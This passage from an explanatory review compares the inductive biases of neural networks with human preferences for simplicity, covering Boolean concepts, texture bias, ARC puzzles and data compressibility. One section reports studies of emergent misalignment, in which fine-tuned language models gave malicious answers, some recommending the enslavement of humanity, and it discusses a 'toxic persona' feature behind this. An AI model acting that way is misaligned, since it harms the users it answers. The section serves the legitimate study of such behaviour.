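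The prediction also depends on which operations the formulas treat as basic. If "exactly one of these two" were a basic operation alongside AND and OR, parity would take only three mentions, fewer than type IV, and should then be easier to learn. Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *Simplicity*, call this the representation problem. A prediction based on a rule's length therefore needs an assumption about how the mind represents the rule. People may also prefer the simplest pattern they can find but fail to find a simple one, which Chater and Vitányi call a search problem.

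Feldman's participants saw every object with its label, so they never had to guess the label of a new one. The experiment measures how well people can memorise a category, so it is only indirect evidence about their prior. A Bayesian learner has a smaller total loss on a target with more prior weight, so its ease of learning reflects its prior. But a person's difficulty might also come from limited memory or attention.

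Perception gives more direct examples of choosing between explanations that fit equally well. Chater and Vitányi describe a small ellipse on a page, which could be the image of a small ellipse seen face-on or of a much longer ellipse tilted sharply away from the viewer. The two shapes are equally simple and both fit the image, but people see the face-on one. Chater and Vitányi explain that a small change in angle would alter the image of the tilted ellipse much more, so we have to specify its angle more precisely, which takes more bits. Degenerate solutions in a network likewise take fewer bits to specify because their weights need less precision.

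It is less certain how far people's preference for simplicity extends. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called Feldman's result important but asked whether it would hold outside Boolean concepts. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, tested regular and irregular categories in two dimensions and found that description length also accounted well for people's performance there. According to *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, most theories of the time assumed instead that people store individual examples without forming a summary rule. Endress's *In defense of epicycles* (2022) questions the inference from what makes good science to how people think, pointing out that scientists have not judged theories by formal simplicity alone.

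### Networks that have seen no human data

Networks share some of these preferences before seeing any data. When Valle Pérez and colleagues gave random weights to networks with seven-bit inputs, the functions that appeared often tended to have small Boolean expressions. In Mingard's network, parity appeared much less often than the average function, and people find parity the hardest of the six types.

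Carcassi and Szymanik (2022) found that networks trained from scratch on Boolean concepts have a bias for simplicity similar to people's (cited in Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024, *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*). These networks can't have learned the bias from human texts, so this is good evidence for some agreement before training.

The agreement between networks and people covers a narrow range of tasks, in which someone has already divided the world into a few clean features. It also has exceptions, such as Skalse's example of copying a string of bits, which seems trivial to people but is hard for fully connected networks.

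The people in these experiments weren't beginners either. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) attributes people's ability to learn from a few examples to common-sense priors that come from evolution, experience or both. Adults already have those priors when they see the first amoeba, so a network that has learned from a great deal of data may be a better counterpart to them than one with random weights. But if we compare adults with a trained network, we can't tell how much of any agreement was there before learning.

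### Texture and shape

In ordinary photographs of cats, both the outline and the fur indicate a cat, so a network can fit the labels using either. To test which cue networks and people prefer, Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, built images in which the two conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Of the answers that named either the shape or the texture, 95.9 per cent of people's named the shape, compared with 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

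Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Trained on these images, the same architecture chose the shape about 81 per cent of the time. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) found that ordinary data preparation also affects this preference. Aggressive random cropping of the training images strengthened the preference for texture, while colour distortion, noise and blur weakened it.

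The gap has narrowed in some larger models. Dehghani and colleagues (2023) reported that a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters classified images by shape 87 per cent of the time. All these figures come from networks trained on photographs that people took and labelled. The figures show that architecture alone doesn't determine the preference, but we can't tell from them whether the larger model moved closer to people because of its size, its architecture or its much larger set of training images.

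### Number rules and grid puzzles

Language models can learn a new rule from examples in their input, without any change to their weights. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld tested this with an invented word, "bnik". The model reads 20 examples (Alice has 3 of 10 apples and does not have bnik of them; she has 10 of 15 and does) and then judges a new case. The hidden rule varies between tests. For example, "fewer than 5" takes one operator, and "more than 5 and fewer than 10" takes three. The researchers discarded any longer rule that behaved almost identically to a shorter one.

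As the rules grew from one operator to five, average accuracy fell from 83 to 66 per cent for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and from 90 to 74 per cent for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The correlation between complexity and average accuracy was between −0.85 and −0.96 in the four models tested, but each correlation was calculated from only five averages, which leave out the variation among rules of the same length. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld didn't test people on the task, and compared the models only with the general finding that people learn shorter rules more easily. The models had already learned from human text, so the experiment doesn't measure a bias present before training.

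In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compared people and machines directly on puzzles from the first version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a hidden rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. The most frequent wrong answer fits a different rule, in which the rightmost shape turns red. That rule works for the first two examples but not for the third.

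To work out which rule lay behind a wrong answer, they started from a program for the correct rule:

1. A language model reads the puzzle, the correct program and the wrong answer, and proposes changes to a few lines.
2. A computer runs the changed program on the new grid.
3. If the output matches the wrong answer exactly, the program counts as a possible explanation. Otherwise it is discarded.

This explained 49 per cent of the wrong answers LeGris and colleagues analysed from people, and between 51 and 63 per cent of those from two language models, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. On puzzles for which a person had written a correct program, the programs behind people's errors were 19.1 per cent shorter than the correct ones. The procedure tends to shorten programs anyway, so the researchers also ran it on correct answers, where it shortened the programs by 5.2 per cent.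 That leaves about 14 percentage points that this tendency doesn't explain.

The language models also made errors that fit shorter programs than the correct answers did. The table gives accuracy and errors from relying on the wrong feature, such as an object's position instead of its rarity, as percentages. The difference in program length covers only the 56 puzzles that people and all four versions of the models sometimes got wrong.

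| Model | Accuracy | Extra shortening | Errors from the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6 | 11.9 | 63.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 72.3 | 18.6 | 61.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0 | 23.3 | 49.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0 | 29.3 | 42.6 |

People got 59.9 per cent of the puzzles right on a single attempt, and relying on the wrong feature was their most common error too, at 45.2 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B simplified more at lower reasoning effort. LeGris and colleagues think that both people and models settle for a rule that seems good enough.

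This explanation differs from a prior that favours simple rules. Of the human errors that the method could explain, only 1.7 per cent came from a rule that fitted every example, 20.9 per cent from a rule that fitted some of them, and the rest from rules that fitted none. So when people erred, they had usually accepted a rule that the examples contradicted, and had seldom chosen wrongly among several that fitted. For Qwen3.5-27B, the share of errors from rules that fitted every example was higher, at 6.7 per cent, but still small. The puzzle about generalisation concerns these cases, in which the chosen rule fits every example.

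The method also can't detect an overcomplicated answer, because a changed program is never longer than the correct one. Running the method on correct answers adjusts for the average shortening, but some of the unexplained half of the errors could still come from rules more complex than the right one.

People and models both tend to simplify, but their success rates across puzzles correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the versions of the models correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. Their errors also differed. Programs behind the models' errors added arithmetic in 10 to 16 per cent of cases, compared with about 5 per cent for people. People more often left out a single step of drawing or recolouring. LeGris and colleagues suggest that people and models may search for rules with different inductive biases, even though the models learned from what people write.

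### Giving networks human preferences

Training human preferences into networks would help little if networks already started with them. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried such training for language in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They began with a Bayesian model whose prior favours languages with short descriptions in terms of a few basic operations. In a procedure called meta-learning, they drew many artificial languages from this prior and trained a network on one after another, adjusting its starting weights so that it could learn the next language from few sentences.

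The resulting network learned new artificial languages from small samples, much as the Bayesian model does, whereas the same kind of network with ordinary random starting weights needed far more data. The meta-learned network could also learn from millions of words of English, which is impractical for the Bayesian model. Meta-learning changed the prior over weights, φ(w), but not the parameter–function map M. So this architecture can hold a human-like bias towards structured languages, but random starting weights don't provide it. However, the installed prior came from a model that researchers designed, and nobody had measured that prior in people.

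In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used data from people who had looked at three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. The researchers fitted a model to these choices, used it to generate human-like judgements for many more images, and trained several existing vision models on the result. Before this training, the vision models represented fine distinctions fairly well but did not organise the pictures into the broad categories that people use, such as animals and vehicles. The training brought them closer to people and also improved their performance on a range of other tasks, including some with unfamiliar kinds of image.

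This improvement supports the idea that a closer match with people helps on tasks that people set. The models had already learned from large collections of images, so the improvement doesn't measure their bias before training. It shows that learning from human-made images had not been enough to reproduce human judgements of similarity. The extra training also supplied new information about the pictures, so we can't attribute the whole gain to a better prior.

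### A narrow fault that spreads

Language models sometimes generalise in ways that hardly anyone predicted. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) models that already behaved well on a small data set of about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. Afterwards the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers recommended enslaving humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

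*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that two control experiments did not have this effect. One used secure code, and the other used insecure code presented as educational. So the flawed code alone wasn't enough, and the apparent purpose of the answer mattered.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, report that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, attribute the surprise to a mismatch of concepts. People would describe the training data as "insecure code" and the resulting behaviour as "generally evil", and the first description wouldn't lead them to expect the second.

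The survey measured what experts expected a network to do, not what rule they would infer from the same examples, so it does not by itself show that the network's prior disagrees with ours. A person who read thousands of exchanges in which an assistant quietly gave dangerous code to people who had asked for help might well conclude that the assistant was malicious. They might drop that conclusion on learning that the code was for a class. If so, the network generalised rather like a human reader. Other cases fit this explanation less well. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that training on purely aesthetic preferences can also cause the effect, and few readers would infer malice from someone's taste.

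Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and asked each one eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5 per cent after training on good advice from the same field. Even the worst model usually gave an acceptable or incoherent answer. The figures depend on the language model that grades the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports earlier evidence that scores for the same outputs change substantially with the judge or threshold, and that they don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

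### Why the broad rule is easier to learn

At least two rules fit the fine-tuning data, a narrow one, "give bad advice about medicine", and a broad one, "give bad advice" or even "be a bad character". The narrow rule seems more natural to a person who knows what the data set is for, but training often leads to the broad one.

Several studies have investigated why. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of the two solutions by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found the general one much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. A solution is stable if disturbing the weights raises the loss only a little. The estimator of the local learning coefficient (λ) also measures how much the loss rises when the weights move, so singular learning theory offers a natural way to describe this result. But stability at one size of disturbance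 is not the same as λ, and a low λ would itself need an explanation.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for the narrow solution by fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, using different learning rate schedules. No run behaved clearly better on general questions while fitting the training data equally well. This doesn't prove that a narrow solution is rare, because varying the learning rate schedule is a limited way to search, and all the runs may have ended in the same region of weight space.

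Other researchers look for the answer in what the model had learned before fine-tuning. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues compared the internal activity of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity down into many features, each active only occasionally. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original model made that model misaligned, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced the misalignment.

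They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning by rewarding bad advice, even though the model received only a score for each answer, which carries far less information than a written example. They infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. Simplicity again depends on the language we measure it in. In a pretrained model's own language, "be the villain" may be a short instruction, while "be harmful about medicine but decent about everything else" takes a rule and an exception.

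Two further results fit this account. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used the model's activity on each question before fine-tuning to predict 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in alignment scores between questions. This leaves at least half of the variation unexplained, so the fine-tuning data must matter as well. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, in experiments with synthetic tasks, misalignment spread further from tasks that the model had learned well.

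A rival explanation is that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues have evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. They repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Erosion might still contribute in models that have had safety training.

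Vetter and colleagues traced the relevant features to their likely source by looking for texts that activated them strongly. They searched one million web documents as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did.

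So the content alone doesn't explain the effect. The question-and-answer format or the phrasing that language models use may also matter. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found broad misalignment after training on human-written answers from a chemistry forum, which suggests that phrasing by a language model isn't necessary. Downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated answers caused some. Good chemistry answers don't demonstrate bad character, so part of the change in that experiment probably came from fine-tuning itself.

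All of these models had been trained on human-written text, including stories about villains, before the fine-tuning began. A network with random weights has not learned any such stories. If broad misalignment reflects a human way of grouping bad acts together, the models most likely learned that grouping from the text, and the experiments provide little evidence about whether the architecture favoured it from the start.

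## Is the world, or the data people make from it, simple in the way networks favour?

Skalse's explanation of why networks generalise depends on the assumption that the rules behind real-world data usually have short programs. As he says, mathematics can't establish this. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that many recent explanations of generalisation rely on a similar assumption, and that calling it a preference for simplicity makes it seem better supported than it is. They consider three possible defences: the world itself may be simple, people may produce simple data when they collect and label examples, or the assumption may hold only in certain domains.

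### What the theorems support

If a class of functions has low capacity, training error is probably close to true error, whatever process produced the data. This classical guarantee gives people a reason to use a low-capacity class even if they think the world is complicated. If no function in the class suits the problem, the training error will be high and they will notice.

The guarantee doesn't require the functions themselves to be simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the theorems would still apply to a low-capacity class made up entirely of individually complicated functions.

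Large networks can fit random labels, so their capacity is too high for this guarantee to help. Recent explanations rely instead on properties of the function that training finds, which may have a small norm, vary smoothly or have a short program. Researchers call such properties simplicity and conclude that the function should predict well. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that justifies this conclusion. They add that the simplicity of a single function depends on the choice of language, and that this choice is part of the assumption.

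The guarantee in Wilson's bound for functions with short descriptions comes from the small number of such functions, so the bound is not the missing theorem it appears to be. Suppose someone wrote down 2^5,000 random labelling rules before seeing any data, none of them with a short program. Any rule on the list that fitted the training data would get the same guarantee as a function that takes 5,000 bits to write down. However, the list would almost certainly contain no rule that fits, whereas short functions sometimes fit real data. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a similar point about related bounds for compressed networks, which are tight only if a compressible network fits the data.

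Once training has found a short function that fits the data, the bound explains why that function also works on new examples from the same source. We still have to explain why real data can so often be fitted by a function that is short in a language that suits networks. The classical theory has a similar gap, since it doesn't explain why a small class would contain a good function. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept this, but note that the classical advice to keep the class simple is useful even without an explanation.

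### A simple world

Perhaps the data are simple because the world is. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss the philosopher E. K. Chen (2025), who proposes that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. He treats this as a basic principle of reasoning that we can't justify further. They cite *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2017) by Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick for the claim that the world is in fact simple.

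Physics gives us some reason to expect simple patterns, because nearby things usually influence each other more than distant things do, and the same laws apply everywhere. A black-and-white image with 1,000 pixels can take 2^1,000 forms, so a table of their probabilities would need about 10^301 entries. But suppose we draw the pixels one at a time, and the colour of each depends only on four neighbours already drawn. Those neighbours have 16 possible combinations of colours, so if the same rule applies everywhere, 16 probabilities describe the whole distribution, apart from the edges.

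However, simple laws don't guarantee learnable data. A coin obeys the same laws of motion as a falling stone, but the result of a toss depends on details of the throw that nobody records. A good cipher has a short program, but its output is meant to look random to anyone without the key. A network can generalise only if the recorded inputs have a simple relationship to the labels and the network can find that relationship.

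Sterkenburg and colleagues also think the claim is too sweeping to be credible and explains little. If we infer from the success of machine learning that the world is simple, we can't then use that simplicity to explain the success. To avoid this circularity, we need evidence of simplicity that doesn't come from networks.

### How compressible are real data?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence of this kind in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They compressed a collection of Amazon reviews and a collection of recorded speech with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor, then shuffled the data and compressed them again.

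| Data | Compressed size | Compressed size after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 393.2 MB | 836.7 MB |
| LibriSpeech (recorded speech) | 8.36 GB | 9.69 GB |

Shuffling keeps the contents but destroys their order, so the order accounts for a 53 per cent saving for the reviews but only 14 per cent for the speech. A better compressor might find more structure, since the size of a compressed file gives only an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity.

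These figures describe the inputs, whereas a classifier has to predict labels. To measure the complexity of labels, Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks as compressors. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have 50,000 images in ten classes, and the sender wants to transmit the labels. A direct list takes about 166,000 bits. If the sender also transmits a network, each label takes only −log₂ of the probability that the network gives it. With an average of 0.4 bits per label, 40,000 bits for the network and 20,000 bits for the program that runs it, the total is 80,000 bits. (The first two figures are invented, but the program that Goldblum's group wrote did take about 20,000 bits.)

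Goldblum and colleagues kept the networks small by training them along only 250 to 5,000 randomly chosen directions in weight space and then rounding the result. This compressed the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and most of the data tables they tried to well below the size of a direct list.

This proves that the labels have short descriptions. But a search that uses networks finds only the kinds of simplicity that networks can detect, so this experiment can't measure how often labels follow a simple rule that networks miss.

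A second experiment tests whether a bias designed for images also suits other data. Goldblum and colleagues took tables from areas such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each column into a pixel, and gave the resulting images to a small convolutional network. Such networks are designed for data in which neighbouring pixels are related, and there is no reason to expect that here. The network still predicted the labels well, and a bound like Wilson's, based on the network's compressed size, accounted for most of its accuracy. This is good evidence that images and tables share some structure that networks can exploit.

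### Preferences that networks learn from data

Goldblum and colleagues also examined whether language models favour simple sequences. They generated sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned each sequence a probability that fell roughly exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. Larger versions of the model gave simple sequences more probability than smaller ones did.

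GPT-3 had already learned from a huge amount of text, so to separate the effect of training, Goldblum and colleagues generated 100,000 sequences of 100 binary symbols with each of several GPT-2 models. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated.

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, smallest version | 98.00 |
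| Trained GPT-2, smallest version | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, largest version tested | 46.34 |

The difference between the untrained model and coin tosses is too large to be chance, but it is tiny compared with the effect of training. A small difference in the average could still come from a strong preference for a few sequences. If one sequence in 270 were a single repeated symbol, the average would fall by 0.36, although coin tosses would practically never produce such a sequence. Even so, most of the trained models' preference for repetition came from the text, so their agreement with real data doesn't show that the architecture matched the data before training.

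### Simplicity that people put into the data

Sterkenburg and colleagues also consider whether simple patterns come partly from how people make data. People decide what to measure, which examples to keep and how to classify them. CIFAR-10, for example, sorts small photographs into classes such as cars, birds and frogs. Someone could instead label each photograph by whether it was taken on an even-numbered day. The world determines both sets of labels, but hardly anyone would make a data set from the second, and a network would probably learn nothing useful from it.

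This account doesn't require people to build the patterns in by hand. An image network receives only pixel colours and has to find the pattern itself. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that people leave simple patterns in data when they collect and sort it, and that a learner can find these patterns if it can try a great many and is biased towards simple ones. They acknowledge that people do little to construct some data. Language model developers, for example, mostly gather text from the internet, although people wrote that text for other people to understand.

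If this account is right, the human prior helps to explain why networks succeed even if the world has no general bias towards simplicity. People choose categories that they find easy to tell apart, and a network that shares enough of their biases will learn those categories easily too. But this explanation depends on human and network biases overlapping, and they don't always. ImageNet networks could learn their labels from texture, whereas the people who made the data mostly relied on shape.

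### Natural images

Another option is to explain success one domain at a time instead of making a general claim. *DNNs, dataset statistics, and correlation functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025), which Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, does this for photographs. Batterman and Woodward argue that natural images follow very specific probability distributions with two main characteristics. The first is higher-order correlations, which are statistical relationships among three or more pixels. The second is power-law scaling, in which a statistical quantity changes as a fixed power of the scale. In their view, this structure comes from the world, and deep networks succeed because they are good at finding and using it.

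This is more informative than calling images simple, because people can measure these properties without training a network. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt whether Batterman and Woodward would call the structure simplicity.

The statistics of the images can't be the whole explanation, though. When Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the images kept all their correlations, but the networks predicted labels for new images no better than chance. The labels also have to depend on the structure in the images. This is plausible for everyday objects, which produce much of that structure, but it relies on people choosing labels that refer to objects.

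### Where the standard bias fits badly

If the bias of standard networks suited all real data, changing it should rarely help. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested this by learning a new activation function, the fixed nonlinear function inside each unit, for each of more than 20 data sets. The activation function has a strong effect on which functions a random network computes, so changing it changes the bias. Their method starts with a curve made of about 50 straight pieces, then repeats four steps:

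1. Draw new starting weights and a new division of the data into training and validation examples.
2. Train the network on the training examples with the current curve.
3. Measure the loss on the validation examples.
4. Adjust the curve slightly to reduce that loss.

They then fix the curve and train a new network with it in the usual way. The weights start afresh each time, so the curve can't simply store one good solution.

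For image classification, the new functions hardly improved on ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, a common, smooth variant of ReLU. When it started from a flat line, it found a wavy function that looked quite different but worked about as well. So ReLU isn't the only function that suits these tasks.

The results changed when the same networks had to output the class number, from 0 to 9, instead of choosing among ten separate classes. The table gives accuracies in per cent after rounding each output to the nearest class number. The last row covers 22 tasks such as modular addition, with one new function for all of them.

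| Task | ReLU | Learned function |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 42.9 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 16.1 | 22.6 |
| Algorithmic tasks | 19.9 | 61.5 |

The two versions of the image tasks use the same photographs and categories but write the labels differently. In CIFAR-10, the class numbers put classes such as aeroplanes and birds in an arbitrary order, so a small change in the image may require a large jump in the output. Teney and colleagues found that for these tasks, unlike ordinary classification, the more accurate networks computed functions that varied more sharply. Whether the data suit the network can therefore depend on how people choose to write the labels.

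Models of tabular data often need sharp jumps too. The number of passengers on a train may change abruptly between Friday and Saturday, although the two days are adjacent. On 16 real tables, ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees, which combine many sequences of questions about single columns. Learning the activation function largely closed the gap. Learning a separate one for each column worked even better and sometimes beat the trees. Teney and colleagues show these results only in charts. The best level of complexity differed between tables, and ReLU did quite well on some.

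A learned function's roughly 50 adjustable values might give it an advantage over a fixed one, but they hardly helped with image classification, and even tanh with a single adjustable multiplier did better than ReLU on almost every tabular dataset. The main limitation is that Teney and colleagues used small fully connected networks and ran everything on one laptop. Larger architectures may already correct some of these weaknesses.

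These results don't contradict the experiment in which an image network learned from tables, because a bias can fit a problem far better than chance and still be a poor choice. Goldblum and colleagues showed that networks do much better on real labels than on random ones, while Teney and colleagues showed that other learners can do better still.

### Short programs that networks find hard

Teney and colleagues say that the tasks on which ReLU did badly need more complex functions. They measure complexity by how much the output goes up and down along a straight line between two training examples. By this measure, addition modulo 27 is complex, because the answer repeatedly climbs to 26 and drops back to 0. But a very short program can compute it. With an activation function that resembles a sine wave, the network learned this task about ten times faster than with ReLU.

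As another example, Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers fail on some simple problems with recursive structure, in which parts contain smaller parts of the same kind. They attribute the failures to the limited amount of computation a transformer performs for each input.

Even if every rule in the world had a short program, standard networks would not necessarily suit those rules. For images, smoothness and short programs may often go together, since similar pictures usually have the same label, but arithmetic rules can have short programs without being smooth. An argument that networks succeed because the world is simple therefore has to specify the kind of simplicity, and use the same kind for the world and the networks.

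### How the amount of data changes what networks learn

Data can also fit a network's bias in a way that people didn't intend. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, study data in which several cues predict the label. They treat learning as a search for the shortest message that conveys the labels. If a rule takes L bits to describe and leaves an average of c bits per label to transmit, the total length for N examples is

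L + N·c.

For small N, the description of the rule dominates, so a crude but short rule wins. As N grows, accuracy matters more. A complex rule with values L₂ and c₂ overtakes a simple one with values L₁ and c₁ at

N = (L₂ − L₁)/(c₁ − c₂).

The test uses coloured images of handwritten digits, and the network must decide whether each digit is at least 5. In one version, the shape always gives the right answer and the colour gives it 75 per cent of the time. Relying on colour leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. If the shape rule took 4,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule, a learner would need about 4,900 examples before it switched from colour, the superficial cue, to shape.

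In another version, Marty and colleagues flipped 15 per cent of the labels, so that knowing the shape still leaves 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label. The images come from two sources with opposite colour codes, and a strip of pixels at the edge identifies the source. A network that memorises all 100 possible strips can combine strip and colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones. If this rule took 6,000 more bits to describe than the shape rule, it would give a shorter total description of rule and labels after about 9,800 examples. The network would then do better on new images from the same sources but might fail on images from a new source. Here, more data would lead the network away from shape, the cue that people would consider reliable.

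Marty and colleagues trained small networks on different amounts of data and found that they switched cues close to the predicted points, though more gradually. Across many variants of the two tasks, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

This is less independent than it sounds, because they also estimated L by training networks. They gave a network data in which only one cue was informative and added up its extra loss on new examples until it had learned the cue. For a Bayesian learner with exact labels, the same running total equals −log₂ P(f). A "simple" cue is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The experiment confirms that how quickly a network learns each cue separately predicts which one it will choose. It doesn't test whether networks prefer short programs in some other language.

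Teney and colleagues found a similar preference in images that combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 picture. During training, either part was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks used only the digit and did no better than chance when only the picture was informative. Networks with a different activation function relied partly on the picture, but with enough training they again relied mainly on the digit. These networks fit their training data very well, but a person might have wanted them to learn about the picture.

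### Can success on chosen tasks be evidence?

Image classification is the clearest example of a good match. Teney and colleagues argue that the match exists because researchers found components such as ReLU by trial and error, largely on images.

The match between modern networks and images is real, even though trial and error helped produce it. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone picked the best of 100 million models using 20,000 validation examples, its error on new examples of the same kind would, with 99 per cent probability, be at most 3.4 percentage points higher than on the validation examples. But people partly created the match by adapting the networks, so we can't conclude that images suit neural networks in general, let alone that the whole world does.

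People may also select the tasks on which networks succeed. If researchers tried networks on 1,000 kinds of problem and dropped the 900 where the networks failed, the networks would succeed on every remaining task. The same would be true if the networks had failed on only 100. We therefore can't judge from the surviving tasks how widely the bias fits, unless we also know about the failures.

Goldblum and colleagues remark that it doesn't matter if learners fail on problems we don't want to solve. This is fair if we only want to know whether networks will be useful, because then only the task distribution matters. But people also want to solve problems that no learner handles well. They have long wanted to predict earthquakes, for example, and a failed attempt is unlikely to become a standard benchmark.

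Evidence is stronger when nobody chose the task to suit the network, so an image network's success on airline delays is stronger evidence than another success on photographs. The counterexamples may be skewed the other way. Teney and colleagues looked at domains where they expected the simplicity bias to do harm, and they took their tables from researchers who had asked why trees still beat networks on such data. Neither group sampled from the full range of problems people want to solve, so we can't use their results to estimate how often a standard network's bias will suit a new problem.
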